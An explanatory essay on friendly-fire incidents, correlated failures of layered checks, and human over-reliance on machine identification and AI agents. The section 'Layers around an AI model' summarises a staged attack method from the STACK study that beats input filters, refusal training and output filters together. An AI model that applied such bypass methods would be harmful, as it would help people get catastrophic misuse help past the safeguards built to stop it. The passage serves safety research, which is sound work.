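Time pressure and poor information led to civilian deaths long before AI recommended targets. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian airliners shared with military jets. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. A well-equipped crew had made the same kind of mistake that causes friendly fire, although this attack doesn't count as friendly fire because the airliner was neutral.

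### A reply from the wrong aircraft

A US Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's memories with recordings from Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's radar, displays and missiles. The recordings show that the airliner's transponder was working and gave an ordinary civilian reply in Mode 3.

However, an operator also reported a reply in Mode 2, which only military aircraft use, with a code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The recordings contain no such reply from the airliner. To read an aircraft's codes, the operator placed an electronic window over it on the screen, but the window did not move with the aircraft. He apparently left it over Bandar Abbas for about a minute and a half after the airliner took off. The equipment could then pick up a military aircraft at the airport while he thought he was reading the airliner's codes.

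Once the crew believed they were facing an F-14, operators reported that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although the recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily. The inquiry suggested that people under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. Some later analysts have proposed a more mechanical cause. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant US aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about the wrong aircraft. Both explanations may be partly right.

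The remaining checks did not correct the error. An operator checked an airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The ship broadcast warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The airliner's pilots may not have realised that the few warnings on the civilian frequency applied to them. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but the captain had very little time left to weigh this against the reports of a diving fighter.

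The inquiry recommended better coordination with civilian air traffic control and displays that make altitude easier to read. The Navy began a long research programme on how crews make decisions under stress.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Before firing, the fighter pilots had tried to identify the helicopters with IFF, reported the contacts to an AWACS radar aircraft and flown past for a closer look. Abraham (2026) writes in *Iran war* that a later review by the US Congress's audit office found failures of command, communication, coordination and identification.

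The coalition used one Mode 1 code inside the zone and a different one outside it. Nobody had made this clear to the helicopter crews, who kept using the outside code inside it, so the fighters received no valid reply in Mode 1. The fighter pilots also tried the encrypted Mode 4. The lead pilot saw a friendly response for about a second and then nothing, and his wingman saw none. Investigators never fully explained why Mode 4 failed.

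The AWACS controllers had watched the helicopters enter the zone, but mountains then hid them from the radar. When the lead fighter pilot reported a contact, a controller replied that his screen was clear in that area. After the pilot's next report, the controller saw a return there. Nobody told the fighter pilots that Black Hawks were nearby. The helicopters were still on a different radio frequency, so their crews could not hear the pilots discussing them.

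Visual identification also failed. The lead pilot flew past at high speed and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, the Soviet-designed gunships that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on short wings, which made them look more like Hinds. The wingman then radioed "tally two". He meant only that he could see two helicopters, but his leader took it as agreement that they were Hinds.

The F-15 pilots also had reason to expect no friendly aircraft in the zone, because the coalition's orders required fighters to sweep it before any other aircraft entered. In practice, helicopters often went in earlier, and the pilots did not know that these two had done so.

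Afterwards, commanders tightened the rules for firing, the Air Force gave AWACS crews more training, and the Army painted white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades. A court-martial acquitted an AWACS officer, the only person tried.

### Patriot and the missing missiles

American Patriot batteries went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks. A crew may have only about a minute to stop an incoming missile, so the system's computer classifies each target and recommends when to fire. On 22 March one battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members.

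The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the crew believed they were defending themselves. British investigators found that the computer's criteria were very broad, covering the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. A descending jet could match these criteria.

IFF might have corrected the error, but it failed on both the battery and the aircraft. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1. It sent a Mode 4 query, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had lost power. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they knew less than they should have about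 which aircraft were nearby.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system's computer classified the jet as a ballistic missile. A 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Brookings cites, found that the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Human approval was supposed to be a separate check, but it added nothing if the operator just accepted the classification.

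A Pentagon advisory board later counted 41,000 aircraft flights in the first 30 days of the war and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to stop. As with silent aircraft, real enemies were rare, so even a low error rate would matter. If the computer mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. Nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

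The US Army's manual now tells crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Crews can still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do, which is sensible given how fast those missiles are. But this rule would not necessarily have saved either jet, because it depends on the computer's classification. The computer had misclassified each jet as one of the missile types that crews can still engage automatically.

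Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 study, suggests that an uncrewed system could hold fire and move closer for a better look, because losing a machine is better than killing friendly forces. This option suits a drone better than a Patriot battery, which can't move closer and has soldiers beside it.

### The *Gettysburg* and the Super Hornets

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet saw the missile change course towards them and ejected just before it hit. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

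The Navy released its investigation a year later. The strike group had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected. The returning jets appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts, and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it sometimes displayed out-of-date information, left out Mode 5 replies or failed to match replies with tracks from the ships' shared radar network. The people on duty did not know that it had stopped working that night. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were on their way back, and that nobody had told its members about the fault.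 They therefore could not know that a missing reply was no evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

Several other sources of information were also weaker than usual:

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions | It went down for about three hours earlier that evening and had been unreliable for weeks |
| The ship's own radar | The crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land |
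| The E-2D radar aircraft overhead | Its radar had a fault |
| Knowledge of the plan | The *Gettysburg* took no part in planning the strikes, and many of its watch team did not understand when the jets would return |
| Radio | Some messages went unanswered, and the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed |

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed distractions and the "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. It also reports that someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," and word spread that the ship might be firing at friendly forces, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

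The *Gettysburg* had also had little practice with the carrier, having spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) notes that the Navy cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. A strike group official told investigators that they never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

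Investigators still held the cruiser's captain responsible, because the information available to him, taken together, did not justify firing. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and limited practice. It seems fair that they share responsibility, because the captain made the decision but did not choose the length of the exercise, and his team gave him little help in regaining an accurate picture of the situation.

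The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group as causes. It doesn't mention IFF. But the equipment also mattered, because the Navy found the IFF problem on other types of ship. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and introduced 15 training initiatives. Even with better software, future watch teams will need to know when the system is down.

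### Three jets over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, in the first days of the US war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

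Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account in which a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles. Many people had first assumed that a ground-based missile battery was responsible. Shortly before, an Iranian drone strike on an operations centre at a Kuwaiti port had killed six US service members, and Kuwaiti officials were on edge when their radar detected more aircraft approaching. As with the air defence crews in training exercises, a recent attack may have made the next aircraft look more hostile.

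Video of the incident supports part of this account. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes unauthenticated but apparently genuine footage of an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. The damage suggests short-range, heat-seeking missiles fired from behind, which give little warning because they emit no radar signals.

The short range makes the mistake harder to explain. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the jets and primed him to see an enemy, but he found even that barely plausible. An accidental launch could explain one loss, but hardly three. The Black Hawk case shows that a close look does not guarantee correct identification, but those F-15 pilots made one mistaken judgement about two helicopters flying together. It is unknown whether the Kuwaiti pilot made one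 judgement about a group or three separate ones.

Later sources have added little. Janes, a defence publisher, called the claim about a single Kuwaiti fighter uncorroborated. It also reported that Iranian pilots claimed their own air raid had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious motive to take credit. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which runs into September 2026, still lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses. The public still doesn't know what IFF indicated or whether Kuwaiti controllers were using it, so the case can't yet show whether the equipment failed or someone ignored it.

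### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers recovered him in good condition. Two days later CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that the assessment is preliminary and a full investigation is under way. The incident followed Iranian drone and missile threats to American forces and commercial ships.

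An unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the F-16 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), but it was unclear whether anything had directly hit it (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Iran's armed forces had already said that another American F-16 shot it down by mistake, while an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account. CENTCOM has not identified the other aircraft or explained what its crew saw, so any claim about an IFF fault would be a guess.

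On the day of CENTCOM's statement, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, explained that there "is nothing 'friendly' about so-called friendly fire" and that the military owes its members accurate terms. *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026) questions whether the new term is more precise or just presents such incidents differently.

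The new term, "incorrect targeting", is less precise than the old one about whose side the victims were on. The Pentagon applies it only to attacks by friendly units on US or allied forces, but in ordinary English it would also describe the attack on Flight 655 or a bomb aimed at the wrong enemy building. It also draws attention to the final decision to shoot, whereas the older US Army breakdown of incidents found that poor coordination was the main cause more often than misidentification.

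### Checks that fail together

A crew with several checks seems much safer than a crew with one. Suppose a friendly aircraft has three protections, such as IFF, a shared map of positions and a well-briefed crew, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together only one time in 1,000:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that half of each protection's failures have a shared cause that disables all three at once. The chance of a joint failure is then:

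P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × s³

Here c is the 5% chance that the shared cause occurs, and s is the roughly 5.3% chance that a protection fails when the shared cause is absent. The result is slightly over 5%, about 50 times higher than before. Anyone who tested each protection separately would find the same 10% failure rate in both cases and could easily miss the difference.

In the four best-documented cases, checks that looked separate had something in common:

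| Aircraft lost | Checks that looked separate | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | IFF codes and altitude reports | Operators who expected an F-14 interpreted and passed on both |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | IFF codes, radio and the flight schedule | All relied on the coalition coordinating Army helicopters with Air Force fighters |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | The computer's classification and the operator's approval | The operator relied on the computer's classification |
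| Navy F/A-18, 2024 | IFF, Link 16 and the crew's knowledge of the plan | One poorly integrated team had to notice the faults in all of them |

Shared causes do not explain everything. The Tornado's transponder probably failed for reasons unrelated to the battery's missing communications equipment, and the helicopter landing on the *Gettysburg* was unrelated to the fault in the E-2D's radar. Across tens of thousands of flights, some failures will coincide by chance. Investigators also study the cases in which every check failed, so their inquiries show how layers can fail together but can't be used to estimate how often this happens. On other days when IFF was down, many aircraft may have survived because a controller or a pilot noticed in time.

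### When practice drifts from the design

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied the Black Hawk case, used the term "practical drift" for the way everyday practice gradually moves away from written procedure. Each departure usually makes sense to the people involved. Helicopter crews had passengers to deliver and could not always wait for the fighters, so they sometimes flew ahead of them, and this worked for a long time. It became dangerous when the fighter pilots acted on the written rule while the helicopter crews followed the everyday practice.

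On the *Gettysburg*, people drifted into tolerating faulty equipment. IFF and Link 16 failed so often that the faults became part of normal operations, and the strike group left many of them unresolved even though its procedures still assumed the equipment worked. Cutting the joint exercise also removed the best chance to discover, without live missiles, that several weaknesses might occur at once.

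The Patriot crews had a related problem even when they followed their instructions. The designers and planners had prepared for many enemy missiles, but the sky was full of friendly aircraft. A procedure can become unsafe even when everyone follows it, if conditions change and nobody revises the assumptions behind it.

### Layers around an AI model

AI developers also depend on layers, typically refusal training plus two misuse filters, one for requests and one for answers. If each layer stopped 90% of attacks and the layers failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would succeed.

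McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested whether such layers are as strong as they look. They built an open-source version, using a language model prompted with a few worked examples to filter both requests and answers. They then used existing attacks to seek answers to ClearHarm, a collection of requests for help with catastrophic misuse, and none of the requests succeeded.

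The researchers then attacked in stages. They looked for wording that got past the input filter, wording that overcame the model's refusal, and wording that would get an answer past the output filter if the model repeated it. Combining these in one prompt raised the success rate from 0% to 71%. An attack developed on a different set of safeguards still succeeded against the target 33% of the time. This suggests that safeguards from different developers can share weaknesses, so an attacker might practise on a system that nobody is monitoring.

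An attacker benefits greatly from knowing which layer blocked an attempt. Suppose finding wording that beats one layer takes about 100 attempts. An attacker who knows which layer refused can beat three layers one at a time in about 300 attempts. If the system reveals only that the attempt failed, the attacker may have to search through 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, combinations. Real attackers can take shortcuts, but the comparison shows why *STACK* recommends hiding which layer refused. Hiding this also makes explanations of refusals less helpful to honest users.

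The experiment supports the comparison with friendly fire because it shows that layered safeguards can do well in tests and fail badly under conditions the tests left out. The cause is partly different, though, because an AI attacker deliberately looks for a way through every layer, while nobody planned the failures in the *Gettysburg*'s IFF, radar coverage and change of watch that night. Even layers with unrelated weaknesses can fail together if one prompt exploits all of them. *STACK* also does not test for drift, because the researchers built their safeguards for the experiment and did not have staff running them for months.

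AI developers have a considerable advantage over a navy because they can send thousands of attacks through the complete system, switch off one layer at a time and count how often the other layers catch what it would have stopped. A strike group cannot fire live missiles at its own jets to test its safeguards, so it depends on joint exercises.

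## How people rely on a machine's identification

A person who acts on a machine's identification is another safeguard that can fail. Researchers test this in simulations by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they copy its mistakes. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, like the Patriot operator who approved a faulty classification, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting a system's advice in favour of one's own less reliable judgement.

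### Better judgement or a quicker trigger

A shooter with a new identification aid may hit more enemies because he has become better at recognising them, or only because he fires more often. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Sensitivity is the ability to tell enemies from friends. Response bias is the readiness to fire when unsure, which corresponds to the firing threshold.

Researchers calculate sensitivity from two figures. The hit rate is the share of enemies that the shooter fires on, and the false-alarm rate is the share of friends that he fires on:

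d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is sensitivity, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who fires on friends at the same rate as on enemies has a d′ of 0, however high that rate is.

Take three invented cases:

| Shooter | Enemies fired on | Friends fired on | Calculation | d′ |
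|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 84% | 16% | 1.0 − (−1.0) | 2.0 |
| Aid A | 93% | 31% | 1.5 − (−0.5) | 2.0 |
| Aid B | 93% | 7% | 1.5 − (−1.5) | 3.0 |

Both aids raise the hit rate equally, but aid A doesn't make the shooter any better at telling enemies from friends. Among 100 enemies and 100 friends, he fires on 9 more enemies and 15 more friends than he would without it. That might be worthwhile if sparing an enemy were far worse than hitting a friend, but the commander could get the same result without the aid by ordering crews to fire more readily.

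### Rifles with transponders and maps with blue dots

In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) compared two aids for soldiers on foot. They adapted a commercial shooting game and recruited 24 volunteers from a Canadian defence laboratory and local universities. Each volunteer guarded a checkpoint while computer-controlled figures crossed the view one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in their weapons, uniforms, way of walking and whether they were aiming a rifle.

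Each participant did the task with no aid, with a rifle-mounted IFF set whose light turned blue for a friend, and with a handheld map that showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. Both aids raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, so d′ rose. The two aids did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

Instructions can also change response bias. Volunteers in earlier trials had worried so much about shooting friends that they let enemies pass. Bryant and Smith therefore told the new volunteers that the enemy was planning to attack an orphanage, which made sparing an enemy seem much worse.

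In a second experiment, with 24 more volunteers, the map sometimes ran ten seconds late. When it did, people shot significantly more friends, while the hit rate stayed above 90%. A moving friend was no longer where his dot was, so he could look like an unmarked enemy. Warning people about the delay did not help. They still had to work out where each dot should have been. Real military displays of this kind typically lag by several minutes.

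Bryant and Smith found that people had a stronger tendency to fire when the map was late, but found no significant fall in d′, a measure of how well people tell targets apart. This is weak evidence that the ability was unchanged, because the group was small and its scores varied widely. If the hit rate stays the same and the false-alarm rate rises, d′ falls.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes an experiment with an identification device on M16 rifles, in which a poor aid also mainly put friendly targets at risk. The device's reliability and the visibility both affected how many friendly targets people engaged, but neither significantly affected how many threats they missed. Using the device did not noticeably slow people down.

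Trials with serving soldiers are rarer and smaller. *An experiment on the utility of blue force tracker* gave a friendly-position display to two section commanders and a section of eight soldiers. They found it effective for small teams, with no extra mental load, but a trial this small could easily have missed a moderate increase.

### When the advice comes first

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which the timing of advice seemed to matter more than its quality. Participants looked at about 200 photographs of army training land, each for three quarters of a second. Half of the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. A "contrast detector" then reported whether a soldier was present, and the participants gave their own answer. The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the researchers told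 each group how accurate its detector was.

People gave a wrong answer 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues took this as a sign of over-reliance, and found the same pattern whatever the detector's reliability. But anyone who gives advice any weight will do worse when it is wrong. The two percentages also don't show how often the detector is right or wrong. If they applied to the 90% detector, people viewing 100 photographs would make about 3 errors on the 10 it got wrong and 12 on the 90 it got right. With the 60% detector, they would make about 11 errors on the 40 it got wrong and 8 on the 60 it got right. So with a good aid, most of the remaining mistakes may come from ignoring it.

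In another set of studies, participants answered first and saw the detector's answer afterwards. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the detector's, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among those who had just learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Nearly a quarter of participants in one study explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

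These studies differed in the task as well as the timing. Some participants chose whose score to use after 200 photographs, while others weighed advice on each one. Those choosing a score may also have preferred to be paid for their own work. Still, the results show that people can rely too much on an aid in one procedure and too little on the same kind of aid in another.

In three later studies of the same task, *The role of trust in automation reliance* found that people at first trusted the detector but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. Explaining why the detector might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

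An aid may need to reach a minimum reliability before it helps. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier reviews put this threshold at about 70%, below which automation interferes with performance. That figure is an average across many kinds of task, and Monfort cautions against applying it to target identification without further tests. An aid that displays its confidence may avoid the need for a single threshold. When Spain (2009) had 115 people search simulated radar images for hidden targets, the aid's stated confidence influenced how much they trusted and followed it.

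### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment on identification advice involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds, each with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, the person then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

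People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With two possible answers, random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so people probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. This may have been reasonable, since the average participant had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds without time pressure, little better than chance. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

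Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know whether knowledge of AI affects how much people rely on it. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with slightly higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. The pattern fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, but the differences are small, and a changed answer can be a correction or a mistake.

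In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with future army officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture:

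| Result | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were much less likely to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may be the reason, but acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it. The cadets were also far better at the task and more often male, and they took the survey three years later. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores and sex, but other differences between people who choose West Point and people who don't could still explain it.

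The 44% in the last row appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Only about half of the advice was correct, so 44% of all rounds is almost nine tenths of the rounds with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues interpret the figure as evidence of widespread algorithm aversion, though they also note that confidence in a first answer can look like distrust of the aid. The experiment is much better evidence about following bad advice than about rejecting good advice.

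### Changing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) made the consequences more vivid. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from drone strikes, then played the operator of an armed drone. Pictures of possible targets flashed past, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could reconsider.

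When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to little better than guessing. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and a more humanlike appearance increased trust only slightly.

The participants could not look at the symbol again and did not know that the robot was guessing, so someone unsure of their memory might reasonably have taken a second opinion seriously. But the experiment shows that people will change a decision to kill on a machine's advice without any evidence that the machine is reliable.

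People's assumptions about an unknown person can also affect whether they support an attack. Researchers asked more than 2,000 people whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy if the bomb would also kill a bystander. According to Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent*, about one in four Americans supported the strike when the bystander was a civilian, but 53% did when the bystander was "unidentified". An aid that labels a target "unknown" could therefore make people more willing to attack it, even though the label is not evidence that the target is hostile.

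### What simulations cannot show

Participants in these experiments are in no danger, but a tank crew that waits too long may die, and its members may have slept only three hours. Real crews can also ask questions over the radio, whereas most participants decide alone from a single picture. Bryant and Smith describe their own game as a simplified version of a soldier's task, with low-resolution graphics, and call for trials in realistic conditions.

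Identification aids in simulations are wrong far more often than most equipment that armies use. Researchers need frequent errors to get enough data from a session of an hour or less, but frequent errors make people more cautious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a system work correctly for six months may check it less than any participant did. Soldiers could therefore accept a machine's identification uncritically more often in the field than participants do in the laboratory, although fear of killing a colleague could make them do so less often.

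Simulation experiments on individuals miss the influence of orders. If a procedure requires operators to follow the computer unless they can prove it wrong, those who follow it are obeying the procedure rather than showing a personal bias. Simulations are therefore more useful for comparing two displays or two procedures than for predicting how many operators will make a mistake in war.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

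Many people now supervise AI agents in ordinary work. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or running commands on a computer. Agents often ask for permission before an action that could do damage. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

A 93% approval rate does not show how carefully users checked. In signal detection terms, it gives neither the hit rate (the share of harmful actions they stopped) nor the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions they stopped). Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and two users each reject 70. A careful user might stop 9 of the harmful requests along with 61 harmless ones, while a careless user who rejected requests at random would stop fewer than one harmful request on average.

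Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but it works only if they notice trouble in time to prevent damage. The users who stayed long enough to become experienced may also have been more trusting from the start.

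*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. These findings rely on self-reports, and people may be confident in the AI because they have checked it before.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a visible safety feature, such as a notice that a filter has checked an action. To measure it, researchers could show the notice to a random half of users, plant the same harmful actions in both groups and compare how many each group stopped. The nearest evidence is that some readers took unmarked headlines to be verified, but reading a headline is quite different from approving a command.

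### Which remedies have measured effects

Telling people how reliable an aid is can help them judge how much to rely on it. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated rifle-mounted aid that identified friends but labelled everyone else "unknown", including friends with broken transponders. The aid's reliability varied, and half of the participants were told its level. Those participants matched their readiness to fire to the aid's reliability more closely than the others, who had to work it out for themselves.

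Other results show the limits of telling people how reliable a machine is. The people looking for camouflaged soldiers knew the detector's accuracy from the start, but this did not change the pattern of their errors. Dzindolet and her colleagues suggested that repeating the information throughout the task might work better. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing. But the better-tested adviser was just as likely to be wrong, so trusting it more did not help them. People with the delayed map knew exactly what was wrong with it and still shot just as many friends. A statement of reliability seems useful when it is accurate for the task and gives people information they can act on, such as how much to suspect an "unknown" target.

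Seeing a machine make mistakes during training can lead people to check its advice more thoroughly. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it give wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the information behind its advice, though not all of it. The experiment does not show that such training would prevent deaths in combat. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* argues that soldiers should also practise not letting their expectations sway what they see, but it proposes research and reports no measured benefit.

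Requiring people to make a judgement before they see the advice has better support outside the military. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that procedures of this kind, which make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the suggestion, though people liked them less. But the requirement is not sufficient, because participants in the drone and aircraft experiments also answered first, and many then gave up correct answers. It may also encourage people to stick to a wrong first answer, as the cafeteria coupon studies suggest.

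Making a separate judgement before seeing the machine's takes time. A Patriot crew with a minute to stop a missile may not be able to do it, and a programmer can't predict each of an agent's several hundred commands before seeing it. Developers could reserve this step for the few actions that would be hardest to undo, such as deleting a database.

If people record a judgement before seeing the machine's advice, an organisation can also compare their first and final answers with the truth and count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. Where nobody knows the truth, supervisors can plant cases with known answers, as airports already do by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. AI developers could use the same method to measure how often users catch actions they should reject, which an approval rate doesn't show, provided that the planted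 actions can't do harm if a user approves them.

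## Whether safety features lead to riskier use

People may take more risk with a safety feature even when they know exactly how well it works. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that reliable identification "could open up new tactical options". A commander who would once have waited for daylight may attack at night after learning that friendly fire has become less likely. This is called risk compensation. He knowingly gives up some of the added safety for something else he wants.

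Over-reliance is a mistake about how good the device is, whereas people who are compensating for the added safety already know its error rate and choose to take more risk. One way to tell the two apart is to give people the true error rate. Those who had trusted the device too much should become more careful, while those who were compensating would carry on as before. Many people probably do some of both.

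Armies want some of the extra activity. A US Army list of friendly fire's harmful effects on a unit includes reluctance to operate in poor visibility, reluctance to call on supporting weapons and a loss of aggressiveness. A device that eased the fear of friendly fire would probably reverse some of these effects.

Forces can also use an advantage to be more careful. In the 1991 Gulf War, American crews could see and shoot further than the Iraqis, and in many friendly-fire incidents the shooter was in no immediate danger and could have taken more time. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that forces with such an advantage might adopt stricter rules for firing. It added that the encirclement of the Iraqi army might have failed if the advance had been slower.

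### How much extra use cancels the benefit

The total harm from an activity depends on how much of it there is and how harmful each instance is:

total harm = uses × harm per use

Suppose a safety feature blocks a share s of the harm from each use. If use then grows by a factor of g, total harm becomes g × (1 − s) times its old level. The growth exactly cancels the benefit when:

g = 1 / (1 − s)

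| Share of harm blocked | Growth in use that cancels the benefit | Total harm if use triples |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.2 times | 2.5 times the old level |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 0.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 0.03 times |

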